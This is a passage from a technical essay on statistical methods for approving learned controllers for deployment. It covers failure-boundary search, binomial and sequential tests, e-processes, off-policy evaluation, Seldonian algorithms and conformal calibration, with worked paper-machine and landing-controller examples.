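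The weight γ rises during the search. After t iterations, it is

γ = 0.5 + 1.5 × (1 − e^(−t/50)),

which gives 0.5 at the start, about 1.45 after 50 iterations and 1.93 after 150. Jang and colleagues want the search to explore broadly at first and later concentrate on scenarios that matter for the contract. The table applies the formula to three invented scenarios, with the rescaling factors set to 1.

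| Scenario | μ | σ | w | a at γ = 0.5 | a at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise, long delay | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Moderate noise | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 1.48 |
| Light noise, short delay | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1.95 |

At first, the program simulates the heavy-noise scenario, which is rare but lies on the predicted boundary and has a very uncertain score. Late in the search, it chooses light noise, even though the predicted score there is three standard deviations above the pass mark and another run would add almost no information. This happens because the third term, which can reach 10, is added to the first two, which together vary by at most 3. This does little harm if the contract spreads its scenarios evenly, because w is then similar everywhere. In Jang and colleagues' illustration, the simulated scenarios still cluster near the boundary. But on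 a plant with a few very common conditions, the search could run many of its simulations far from any failure.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, avoid this problem when searching for the boundary. They compute a value that combines closeness to the boundary with uncertainty, then multiply it by a power of the scenario's likelihood in operation, so a common scenario that reveals nothing gets a low value. The power shrinks as the search proceeds, so likelihood matters most at the beginning and hardly at all at the end, the reverse of Jang and colleagues' schedule. Moss and colleagues, who developed their method for certifying aircraft systems, also want to map every region of failure so that developers can correct the weaknesses, whereas an approval decision can ignore a region that the contract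 makes very unlikely.

### How well the search works

Jang and colleagues give a partly theoretical argument that their search makes progress. They call a scenario ambiguous if its predicted score is within a small distance δ of the pass mark. Under their bound, each run reduces the ambiguous share of the contract by at least η·w·σ on average, where η is a positive constant. One factor in η is the probability that an ambiguous scenario's true score is farther than δ from the pass mark. They call the bound semi-empirical because they estimated this probability from their two plants, where it was between 0.3 and 0.5, instead of deriving it. Engineers at another plant would have to estimate it again.

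They also claim that the ambiguous share falls to zero as the number of runs grows. This is generally false for a fixed δ. If 3% of contract scenarios have true scores between 0.79 and 0.81, even a perfect prediction leaves them within 0.01 of the pass mark.

Jang and colleagues cite *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) for the speed of convergence, but the result in that paper was proved for a different search. That search works through a finite list of scenarios and gives each one a confidence interval for its score. It classifies a scenario as above or below the threshold if the interval lies on that side, apart from a small tolerance, and otherwise defers the decision. It always simulates the scenario whose class is most ambiguous, and it uses a larger multiple of σ for its intervals as the runs accumulate. With high probability, every scenario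 ends up in the right class to within the tolerance. Jang and colleagues keep the multiple fixed at 2 and add the contract weight, so the proof does not carry over to their search.

The case for the search method in *DEPLOY-RL* therefore rests on experiments. The method needed 152 rollouts on average, compared with 185 for straddle, the closest alternative. A method that looks for likely failures needed 280, and one based on the disagreement among several neural networks needed 320. The paper's claim of roughly double efficiency is relative to these last two.

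The comparison with straddle is more informative about the contract weight. Straddle chooses the scenario that maximizes 1.96·σ(x) − |μ(x) − h|, where h is the threshold, which is almost the newer search's formula without the third term. Gotovos and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had justified straddle theoretically, yet it comes close to the newer search here. Adding the contract weight saved 33 rollouts, or 18%. That is more than a day of computing on a detailed simulator that takes an hour per run, but it hardly matters on a fast one. Jang and colleagues expect their search to work with about five to ten stress variables, and more would need a different form of the Gaussian process.

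### Why the searched runs cannot give a failure rate

A successful search for the failure boundary produces a very biased sample, because roughly half of the runs near the boundary fail whether the controller is good or bad. Suppose one controller fails in 2% of scenarios and another in 20%. If engineers simulate 152 scenarios near each controller's boundary, both samples might contain about 76 failures. The engineers would learn where each controller starts to fail, but they could not tell from the share of failed runs which one was safer.

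Moss and colleagues treat finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks. Importance sampling is one way to estimate that probability from the search's runs. It weights each run by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of scenario x in operation and q(x) is the probability that the search chose it.

Suppose 95% of contract scenarios are mild and 5% are harsh, and a controller fails in 1% of the mild ones and half of the harsh ones. Its failure rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 3.45%. If the search chooses harsh scenarios 80% of the time, about 40% of the runs fail. Weighting each mild run by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 and each harsh run by 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625 brings the expected estimate back to 3.45%.

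This correction cannot be applied directly to a search like that of Jang and colleagues. Their program always picks the scenario with the highest value, so there is no probability q to divide by, and conditions it never visits cannot enter the estimate. In one version of their method, Moss and colleagues deal with this by drawing scenarios at random, with higher probabilities for higher values. In another, they use the fitted model to predict success or failure at 250,000 grid points and weight each point by its likelihood, but any errors in the model then carry over into the estimate.

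The other problem is that the weights can be very uneven. In the example, a failure in a mild scenario counts 76 times as much as one in a harsh scenario. Of 152 searched runs, only about 30 would be mild, and they would usually contain no failure. One failure among them would raise the estimate by about three percentage points, which is more than half the failure limit.

Jang and colleagues avoid both problems by drawing fresh scenarios from the contract, independently of the search. Each run then counts equally, and the share that fails is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Runs from the search cannot be reused for this estimate, even if some are typical of the contract, because the program chose them based on earlier results.

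They need these fresh runs for the earlier controllers in the calibration set, whose labels determine how cautious the decision about a new controller must be. For the new controller, they summarise the searched runs in a few features, such as tail risk and how well the runs cover the boundary, from which a trained model predicts its failure rate. The search on a new controller can stop after about 152 runs only because each earlier controller has already had 500 or more contract runs.

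## Approving one controller from its own test runs

A team that can simulate a new controller on enough scenarios from the contract can judge it without any record of earlier controllers. The engineers freeze the controller, draw N scenarios independently from the contract, simulate each one once and count the failed runs. The controller's failure rate f is then the only unknown.

### An exact bound on the failure rate

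The probability of at most k failures in N runs is

Σ C(N, j)·f^j·(1 − f)^(N − j), summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. This probability falls as f rises. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, published in 1934, is the value of f at which it equals the error level α. Engineers approve the controller if this bound is no higher than the failure limit. A controller above the limit then has a probability of at most α of passing, whatever its exact failure rate. GS and colleagues use this bound because the common normal approximation is unreliable when failures are rare.

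With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − f)^N. Showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence (α = 0.05) requires 0.95^N to be at most 0.05. This takes 59 runs, and each failure raises the number of runs needed.

| Failures observed | Runs needed, 95% confidence | Runs needed, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45 |
| 1 | 93 | 77 |
| 2 | 124 | 105 |
| 3 | 153 | 132 |

The 90% figures come from GS and colleagues, and that confidence level matches the α of 0.10 in Jang and colleagues' contract. A controller whose failure rate is close to the limit needs many runs before approval. For example, one that fails 100 times needs 2,275 runs in total for approval at 90% confidence, an observed failure rate of 4.4%.

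The bound holds only if the runs are independent. GS and colleagues therefore reset the simulator before every run and draw a new initial state and new noise. Repeating one scenario 59 times with the same random numbers would count as only one observation.

### Two bounds and three answers

A small upper bound can justify approval, but a large one does not show that the controller is unsafe, since it may be large only because there were few runs. Rejecting the controller requires a lower bound, which is the value of f at which the probability of k or more failures equals α. The engineers deploy if the upper bound is at most 5%, answer no-deploy if the lower bound is above 5%, and abstain otherwise. The table uses α = 0.05 for each bound.

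| Runs | Deploy | Abstain | No-deploy | Chance of approving a controller that fails in 2% of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 failures | 1 to 6 | 7 or more | 30% |
| 153 | 0 to 3 | 4 to 12 | 13 or more | 63% |
| 500 | 0 to 16 | 17 to 33 | 34 or more | 97% |

All three tests limit false approvals equally well. Extra runs help good controllers, most of which would fail the 59-run test, but they help less when a controller's failure rate is close to the limit. A controller that fails in 4% of scenarios is safe, yet it would pass even the 500-run test only about a fifth of the time.

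With 20 failures in 500 runs, a controller would get Jang and colleagues' label "safe", although the test in the table would abstain.

### Wald's sequential test

A fixed number of runs is wasteful when the answer becomes clear early. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that weighs the evidence after every run. The engineers choose two failure rates, one that they would be glad to accept and one that they must not accept. Suppose these are 2% and 10%, and each error may have a probability of 5%. After s passes and k failures, they compute how much better the lower rate explains the results than the higher one:

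L = (0.98/0.90)^s × (0.02/0.10)^k.

They approve the controller when L reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, reject it when L falls to 1/19, and otherwise run another scenario. Each pass multiplies L by about 1.089, so 35 passes with no failures are enough to approve the controller. Each failure divides L by five, which takes about 19 more passes to make up. Approval therefore comes at run 55 at the earliest with one failure, and at run 75 with two. Two failures in the first five runs are enough to reject the controller.

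By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 52 runs on average for a controller that fails in 2% of scenarios and about 31 for one that fails in 10%. A fixed-length test with the same two error limits needs 89 runs and allows up to four failures.

The test does not limit errors for controllers whose failure rates lie between the two chosen rates. A controller that fails in 5% of scenarios has roughly an even chance of approval, and one that fails in 6% is approved about a third of the time. Thirty-five clean runs therefore do not show that a controller meets a 5% limit. To enforce that limit, engineers must set the unacceptable rate to 5%. With an acceptable rate of 1%, approval then takes at least 72 clean runs. Engineers also need a maximum number of runs, after which they abstain, because a controller whose failure rate lies between the two chosen rates can keep the test going for a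 long time.

Sequential tests are now common in robotics, where every hardware trial takes time. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks robot policies with such tests, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, also cites Wald's papers.

### A Bayesian test of landing controllers

To apply the cost thresholds for deploying, rejecting and abstaining, engineers need the probability p that a controller is unsafe. A Bayesian test computes p, but the engineers first have to choose a prior, which is a distribution that describes their beliefs about the failure rate before any test. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) applies such a test to learned controllers that land a simulated aircraft.

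They start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k failures in N runs, the success rate has a Beta(1 + N − k, 1 + k) distribution. They then compute q, the probability that the success rate is at least 95%, which equals 1 − p. They approve the controller if q is at least 0.95, reject it if q is at most 0.05, and otherwise continue testing. They allow no decision before run 30 and stop at run 100.

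A landing counts as safe only if the aircraft stays within every limit on position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch, and both landing legs make contact. Unlike in Jang and colleagues' weighted score, a good result on one measure cannot offset a bad one on another. Jiang and Yang tested twelve frozen controllers, ten saved at different stages of training with the PPO algorithm and two trained with the SAC algorithm.

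| Controller | Observed success | Final q | Decision | Stopped at run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, 2 million training steps | 99.0% | 0.9645 | approve | 74 |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 0.5729 | undecided | 100 |
| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 0.2415 | undecided | 100 |
| The other nine | 41.3 to 89.8% | at most 0.0123 | reject | 30 to 32 |

The PPO controller trained for 10 million steps shows why an observed success rate is not enough for approval. A rule that approved any controller with an observed success rate above 95% would have approved this one, although q, the chance that it meets the requirement, is only slightly better than even. This q is consistent with four failures in 100 runs. If that was the result, the controller would need another 80 runs without a failure to be approved.

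The reported approval at run 74 does not follow from the stated rule. With a uniform prior, q reaches 0.95 at run 58 with no failures and at run 92 with one. With one failure by run 74, q would be about 0.89. The final q of 0.9645 fits one failure in 100 runs, so approval should have come at run 58 or run 92, depending on when the failure occurred. Jiang and Yang do not explain the discrepancy. The controller would have been approved either way, but the number of runs saved by stopping early is uncertain.

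Deploying at p ≤ 0.05 and rejecting at p ≥ 0.95 minimizes expected cost only if a false approval and a false rejection each cost 20 times as much as abstaining. Jiang and Yang consider false approvals the more serious error, but they leave false rejections to later work. With the costs of 100, 5 and 1 from the earlier plant example, the engineers would approve only at p ≤ 0.01, which takes 89 clean runs under the same prior.

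The uniform prior is a strong assumption because it gives a controller only a 5% chance of being safe before the first run, which is already at the rejection threshold. That may be too pessimistic for a team whose controllers usually turn out safe.

### Checking after every run

Frequent checks give an unsafe controller more chances to pass by luck. Under Jiang and Yang's stated rule, a controller whose failure rate is just above 5% has a 5.1% chance of being approved at run 58 with no failures, and a further 2.7% chance of being approved at run 92 with exactly one. Its total chance of false approval is 7.8%. Jiang and Yang leave measuring how often false approvals occur to future work.

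A Bayesian can reply that q stays correct no matter when the engineers stop testing. If the prior accurately describes the team's candidates, at most 5% of the approved controllers will be unsafe. But if every candidate fails in slightly more than 5% of scenarios, the rule falsely approves almost 8% of them.

The Clopper–Pearson bound has the same problem, because it assumes the engineers fixed the number of runs beforehand. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding runs only while approval remains feasible. Suppose a team follows this advice with the 95% run counts, approving the controller at run 59 if it has had no failures, at run 93 if it has had one, at run 124 if two, and at run 153 if three. A controller whose failure rate is just above the limit then has about a 10.6% chance of approval, more than twice the intended 5%.

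One remedy is to divide the error level among the planned checks. With four checks, each gets 1.25%, and approval at the first check takes 86 clean runs instead of 59. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier certification method for using its whole error budget at several stages without dividing it. The paper suggests confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once, as a possible solution.

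Another way to get such a guarantee is to treat the test as a series of bets against the claim that the controller is unsafe. The engineers start with an imaginary stake of 1. They multiply it by 0.99/0.95 after every pass and by 0.01/0.05 after every failure. If the controller fails in 5% of scenarios, the expected multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1,

and it is lower if the controller fails more often. The bets are therefore fair or losing whenever the failure rate is 5% or more. Such a stake is an example of an e-process, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 1/α to at most α. This limit also holds for someone who watches every run and stops at the most favourable moment, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains.

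With α = 0.05, the engineers approve the controller when the stake reaches 20. This takes 73 runs with no failures, 113 with one, 153 with two and 193 with three. Checking after every run requires 14 more runs than the fixed test when there are no failures, and 40 more when there are three. The multipliers are the same as in Wald's test for failure rates of 1% and 5%, but the approval threshold is 20 instead of 19.

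*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, tests an e-process on 8,000 simulated series of 500 trials, each with a success rate exactly at the limit. For each of six bet sizes, at most 4.71% of the series ever received a certificate, compared with the intended 5%.

The same work shows that a certificate remains formally valid whatever happens later. In its demonstration, one test series produced a certificate at trial 14 and then 340 failures in a row. The 5% limit permits this because it applies to the chance of ever certifying an unsafe system. On a plant, such a series would mean that the early passes were luck or that conditions had changed, and the engineers should withdraw the approval.

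Rejection needs a separate stake that grows with failures. If the engineers double it after every failure and multiply it by 0.90/0.95 after every pass, it does not grow on average when the true failure rate is 5% or less. Five failures in the first 13 runs would then justify rejection. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) likewise runs separate tests for two competing hypotheses. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for checking software that optimises deep-learning models, combines acceptance and rejection in one procedure. It stops when either bound supports a decision and returns "NONE" if neither does before a maximum number of runs.

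Related methods can also work while a controller is running. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses operating data to certify how large a safety margin the controller needs, and limits the chance that any certificate is false.

### Evidence from plant logs

The tests described so far need either a trustworthy simulator or permission to run the new controller. Off-policy evaluation avoids both requirements by using the existing controller's logs to estimate how a new one would perform. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the high-confidence version to a 2015 publication by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh.

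The method is again importance sampling, this time with more weight on logged runs that the new controller would have been likely to produce. Let μ be the existing controller, π the new one, and h the history of measurements and actions up to a given step. The weight of a run is

W = product over all steps of π(action | h) / μ(action | h).

If R is 1 for a run that passes and 0 for one that fails, the average of W × R estimates the new controller's success rate. A statistical inequality then gives a lower bound on that rate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking such intervals before deployment. A narrow interval above the existing controller's performance favours the new controller. If the interval is wide, the log is not enough to show which controller is better, which is a reason to abstain.

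Most plant logs are poorly suited to this method because PID controllers and MPCs are deterministic. They always choose the same action in a given situation, so the log doesn't show what would have happened after a different one. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) shows that if the log lacks some of the new controller's actions, certification is possible only if the new controller would still be better with the worst possible reward after each missing action. A learned controller that departs from the PID controller in the first minute would almost never meet this condition.

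Engineers can add small random changes to the existing controller's actions while they collect the log, but a long run is still unlikely to match the learned controller at every step. Suppose the two controllers hardly differ, so that at each of the paper machine's 480 steps the existing controller has a 99% chance of choosing the same action as the learned one. Only 0.8% of the logged runs would then match throughout. To obtain 59 matching runs, the mill would need about 7,300 logged runs of eight hours each, or nearly seven years of continuous production.

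Methods that use partial matches can do better, and Wang works out the limit of what any method can achieve. He compares the process that produced the log with the most similar process in which the new controller would be no better than the old one. K* measures how far apart the two processes are. Any sound procedure needs at least ln(1/δ)/K* logged runs on average, where δ is the permitted probability of a false certificate. With δ = 0.05 and K* = 0.01, that is about 300 runs. If K* is zero, no amount of logging of the same kind will show whether the new controller is better.

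Wang's own procedure also uses bets, and its result is valid whenever the engineers stop testing. On simulated tasks that require memory, its median number of runs was 1.13 to 1.43 times the theoretical minimum. Certificates in the style of the 2015 method needed 9 to 52 times as many runs as Wang's, or failed altogether. These were small test problems with a known list of possible outcomes, far simpler than a paper machine. Wang's certificate shows only that the new controller is better than the old one. If the old controller fails in 12% of runs, a better one may still exceed a 5% limit.

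### Algorithms that may return no solution

Thomas and colleagues built safety tests into training itself with Seldonian algorithms, introduced in 2019 and named after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user specifies an undesirable behaviour g, for example the failure rate minus 0.05, and the algorithm must satisfy

P(g ≤ 0 for the controller it returns) ≥ 1 − δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a promising controller and the rest, the test data, to compute an upper bound on g. It returns the controller if the bound is at most zero and "No Solution Found" otherwise. The algorithm splits the data because a controller usually looks better on the data used to choose it than it really is. For the same reason, a team that gets no solution cannot keep trying new candidates on the same test data without correcting for the extra attempts.

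*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the scheme to limit harmful answers from language models, and *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies it to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *SMC-ES* (2026) also combines the search for a control policy with a statistical guarantee. It defines a failed run as one that violates a safety limit or earns less than a promised minimum reward.

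"No Solution Found" can mean either that the candidate is unsafe or that there is too little data. Engineers can tell these apart by also computing a lower bound on g from the test data. If the bound is above zero, they choose no-deploy. Otherwise, they abstain.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify a controller it has chosen itself but cannot regulate one that another algorithm trained. A mill could still apply the safety test to a finished controller bought from a vendor, but if the controller failed, the mill would have no way to search for a safer one.

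### Keeping the existing controller where data are thin

A team can use a learned controller only where the logged data support it, rather than approving or rejecting it as a whole. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes the existing policy only where the data cover the alternatives well. On a paper machine, the new controller might adjust the steam differently from the old one for a common grade of paper but behave exactly like it for a rare grade.

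Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, use disagreement between policies to decide where to keep the old policy. Their algorithm uses half the data to find the best policy and others that perform almost as well. For each of these others, it creates a version that abstains wherever that policy disagrees with the best one. It uses the other half of the data to choose among these versions. To improve an existing policy safely, Sawarni and colleagues let that policy act wherever the new one abstains, and they accept the change only if a lower bound from separate data supports it.

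When an abstention scores slightly higher than a random choice between the two available actions, the bound on the loss relative to the best available policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of observations. Without this bonus, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as much data therefore cuts it to about a quarter instead of a half. The faster rate is useful only if abstaining really is a little better than guessing, a condition that a well-tuned fallback controller would normally meet.

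The mathematics covers single decisions between two options, such as whether to treat a patient, and assumes that one decision does not affect the next case. On a plant, this might suit a choice between two starting recipes for each production batch. It does not cover minute-by-minute steam control, where every action affects later moisture. A policy that mixes old and new actions within a run can also take the plant into states that neither controller produced alone, so engineers would have to test the combination as a new controller.

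## Certifying a new controller from the record of earlier ones

A direct test needs fresh contract runs for every controller. A company with records from many trained and tested controllers can instead predict a new controller's safety from a limited number of runs, then add a margin based on how wrong such predictions were for earlier controllers. Conformal calibration is one way to choose that margin.

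### Conformal calibration

Suppose a model predicts the final moisture of a reel of paper from the steam pressure and the machine speed. An engineer checks it on nine reels that she did not use to fit it, and the largest error is 0.8 points of moisture. If these nine reels and the next one were equally likely to come in any order, each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of having the largest error. The next error is therefore at most 0.8 points with a probability of at least 90%, and the engineer can report the prediction plus or minus 0.8.

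The argument uses only the ranks of the errors, so it works for any model and any distribution of errors. A poor model has larger errors and needs a wider margin. With n earlier cases and an error level α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

The formula contains n + 1 because the new case takes part in the ranking. With α = 0.10 and fewer than nine earlier cases, k is larger than n and no finite margin provides the guarantee. Engineers can replace the absolute error with another score that is higher for worse predictions. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the results are then useless.

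The condition that every order is equally likely is called exchangeability. Independent draws from one population satisfy it, and so do draws without replacement from a finite batch, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. They also explain that the calibration cases must be kept out of the model's training because a model tends to fit its training cases too closely. Its errors on those cases are smaller than the error to expect on a new one, so calibrating on them would make the margin too narrow.

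### From searched runs to a decision

Jang and colleagues apply this idea to whole controllers, so each case in their calibration set is one trained controller. The procedure has six steps.

1. The boundary search simulates each controller about 152 times, and a fixed formula summarises the runs in a few features, among them recovery times.
2. A small neural network, the certifier, turns the features into a predicted risk p̂ between 0 and 1. The researchers train it on 200 controllers that they use for nothing else.
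3. They run each of 500 calibration controllers on at least 500 fresh contract scenarios. The label y is 1 ("unsafe") if more than 5% of these runs fail and 0 ("safe") otherwise.
4. Each calibration controller gets the score s = max(0, y − p̂).
5. The margin q is the k-th smallest of these scores.
6. For a new controller, the researchers run the search, compute p̂ and apply this rule:

- deploy if p̂ + q ≤ ε
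- no-deploy if p̂ > ε
- abstain otherwise.

The score penalises only predictions that are too low. A safe controller always scores 0, and an unsafe one scores 1 − p̂, as these invented cases show.

| Controller | Label | Predicted risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | safe | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | unsafe | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| D | unsafe | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The certifier's failure on controller D affects the margin, but the bad prediction that would keep controller B from being deployed does not.

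### Why the bound holds

The claim is that a new controller has a probability of at most α of being both approved and labelled "unsafe". With 500 calibration controllers and α = 0.10, k is 0.9 × 501 = 450.9, rounded up to 451.

1. If the 500 earlier controllers and the new one are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks. It exceeds q, the 451st smallest earlier score, only if it takes one of the top 50 ranks. The probability of this is at most 50/501, just under 10%.
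2. Suppose the rule approves the new controller. Then p̂ is at most ε − q.
3. Suppose the controller is also unsafe. Its score is 1 − p̂, which is at least 1 − ε + q and therefore larger than q.
4. Every false approval is thus a case in which the new score exceeds q, and step 1 limits the probability of those cases.

Jang and colleagues list four assumptions:

- The calibration controllers and the new one, together with their labels, are exchangeable.
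- The scenarios used for the labels are separate from those used in the search and in training the certifier.
- The certifier is fixed, and its training data include neither the calibration controllers nor the new one.
- The failure limit ε is below 0.5.

The last assumption is stricter than necessary, because step 3 works for any ε below 1. The second and third depend on discipline, which a company can audit. The search picks scenarios based on earlier results, but this does not break exchangeability as long as it follows the same procedure for every controller. Giving a favourite candidate a longer search than the calibration controllers had would break exchangeability.

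The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected, but a company normally collects one and keeps using it. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the error for a single set. With 500 controllers and no ties near q, the probability that a new score exceeds q has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points around its mean of 10%. This probability is above 10% for nearly half of all calibration sets, though rarely above 13%. Engineers who want 95% confidence that their own set keeps the probability below 10% can use the 462nd smallest score instead of the 451st.

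### How good the certifier has to be

Suppose 300 of the 500 calibration controllers are safe and 200 are unsafe. The safe ones all score zero, so the 451st smallest score is the 151st smallest among the unsafe ones. Because p̂ cannot be negative, the rule can approve a controller only if q is at most 0.05. So unless at least 151 of the 200 unsafe controllers have a predicted risk of 0.95 or more, the rule approves no new controller, however low its predicted risk.

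The requirement depends on how many calibration controllers are unsafe.

| Unsafe controllers among 500 | Number that must have p̂ ≥ 0.95 before any approval | Share of the unsafe controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | none | 0% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 51 | 51% |
| 200 | 151 | 76% |
| 400 | 351 | 88% |

If the certifier meets the requirement and q is 0.03, the rule approves controllers with a predicted risk of up to 0.02, abstains between 0.02 and 0.05, and returns no-deploy above 0.05. The abstention band is as wide as q, but never wider than 0.05. To get a q of 0.03 with 200 unsafe controllers in the calibration set, the certifier has to predict a risk of 0.97 or higher for most unsafe controllers. Good candidates need 0.02 or lower to be approved, so nearly every prediction has to be close to 0 or 1.

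With 49 or fewer unsafe calibration controllers, q is zero and the abstention band disappears. The procedure then guarantees little, because approving every controller would also produce fewer than 10% false approvals. A project team could easily remove the margin this way by adding 1,600 easy, safe controllers to the 500 in the example, since the 200 unsafe ones would then make up less than 10% of the set and q would fall to zero. The proof allows this only if new candidates come from the same enlarged population, so someone outside the project should decide which earlier controllers belong in the record.

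The boundary between abstaining and no-deploy stays at 0.05 however unreliable the certifier is. If a useless certifier gives every controller a predicted risk of 0.40, the rule rejects them all without evidence against any of them. The proof does not limit false rejections. Under the costs of 100, 5 and 1 in the earlier plant example, rejection was worthwhile only when a controller had at least an 80% chance of being unsafe. A no-deploy answer from this rule is therefore a weak reason to retrain a controller, and engineers could treat most such answers as abstentions.

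### A failure rate or a probability of being unsafe

Jang and colleagues' rule compares the predicted risk with ε, a limit on the failure rate, but their score compares it with a label of 0 or 1, which makes sense if the prediction is the probability that the controller is unsafe. This probability can be very different from the failure rate, since a controller that fails in 8% of scenarios can be almost certain to be unsafe. The table shows the scores of three unsafe controllers when each quantity is predicted perfectly.

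| True failure rate | Score if p̂ is the failure rate | Score if p̂ is the probability of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.92 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0 |

A certifier that predicted every failure rate perfectly would lead to almost no approvals. With 200 unsafe controllers, q could fall to 0.05 only if 151 of them failed in at least 95% of scenarios. Jang and colleagues do report approvals, so either their certifier gave most unsafe controllers a value near 1 or their calibration set contained few unsafe controllers. In the first case, the certifier would be working as a classifier of safe and unsafe controllers.

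But if the prediction is a probability, a cut-off of 0.05 does not correspond to a 5% failure rate. The rule would also reward overconfidence. Suppose someone rounds every prediction to 0 or 1, and 49 of the 200 unsafe controllers end up at 0. Then q is zero, and the rule approves every controller at 0, including about a quarter of the unsafe ones. The guarantee still holds, because 49 is less than 10% of 500.

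Engineers who want to predict failure rates can keep the rule and change the score. They replace the label with the measured failure rate f̃, so that

s = max(0, f̃ − p̂).

The margin then shows how far the certifier underestimates failure rates. If q is 0.015, the rule approves controllers with a predicted failure rate of up to 3.5%. The proof becomes shorter, because an approved controller with a measured rate above 5% must have a score above q. A second margin for overestimates would let engineers reject a controller only when its predicted failure rate minus that margin exceeds 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe dividing the score by an estimate of the prediction's uncertainty, which would widen the margin for unusual controllers and narrow it for familiar ones.

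Engineers who want a probability or any other ranking can use a simpler method, which approves a new controller if its predicted risk is below the 50th lowest among the unsafe calibration controllers. The method falsely approves a new controller only if it is one of the 50 unsafe controllers with the lowest predicted risk among all 501 controllers, which again has a probability of at most 50/501. No unsafe controller has to reach 0.95, and the scale of the predictions does not matter.

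This is an example of conformal risk control, which chooses a threshold that keeps the average of some loss below α. Jang and colleagues use the same name for their procedure, but theirs is ordinary conformal calibration with a one-sided score. Conformal risk control requires that the loss never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. The number of unsafe approvals meets the condition, since a stricter threshold cannot add any, but the unsafe share of approved controllers can rise, because a stricter threshold may remove more safe controllers than unsafe ones.

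### Whether the new controller resembles the earlier ones

The 500 calibration controllers came from 18 combinations of learning rate, network size and a setting that encourages exploration. Jang and colleagues trained each combination from 28 random seeds, which makes 504 controllers. They call this grid a practical approximation to an exchangeable set. The approximation is good for a new controller trained with one of the same 18 combinations and a new seed.

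A controller with a nineteenth setting is a different case, because controllers with the same setting tend to resemble one another. If one setting produces 28 unsafe controllers and the certifier misses them all, those 28 misses amount to a single observation about settings. For grouped data, *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) requires both the groups and the members within each group to be exchangeable. A hand-picked grid of settings does not ensure that the groups are exchangeable, so the company would have to draw its settings at random from the range that future teams will use.

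Even then, the record is effectively much smaller than 500. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) describes a method that draws one case from each group and needs more than 1/α − 1 groups. Eighteen settings are enough for α = 0.10 but too few for α = 0.05, which needs more than 19. With 18 settings and α = 0.10, the margin is the largest of the 18 scores, so one badly misjudged unsafe controller in the draw would block every approval. Repeating the draw and averaging the results makes the outcome depend less on which cases are drawn, but doubles the guaranteed error limit to 2α. Real records would also contain many controllers from some projects and few from others, a case that *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses.

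Selection is a bigger problem because an operator normally trains many candidates and submits the best one, while the calibration set contains every controller in the grid. Suppose 8% of all candidates are unsafe but have features that give them the lowest predicted risks. For a random candidate, the probability of a false approval is 8%, which is within the limit. If a team trains ten candidates and submits the one with the lowest predicted risk, the probability is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Selection can also lower this probability, for example when the team picks its candidate by a separate and reliable safety test, but the certificate doesn't cover selected candidates in either case.

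*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) gives a measured example from robots that follow written instructions. The controller computes its uncertainty each time it plans its next movements, and plans more often when the uncertainty is high. The researchers used runs with a fixed planning schedule to set a threshold that the uncertainty should exceed 10% of the time. On such runs, the uncertainty exceeded it 15.6% of the time. The figure was 33.3% when the controller chose its own planning times, because it kept returning to the uncertain situations that the threshold was meant to flag. These are moments within a run and not whole controllers, but a development team could cause the same kind of error by retraining a controller until the certifier's prediction looks good. Nobody adjusted the earlier controllers in this way, so the errors in their predictions would no longer show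 how wrong the new prediction may be.

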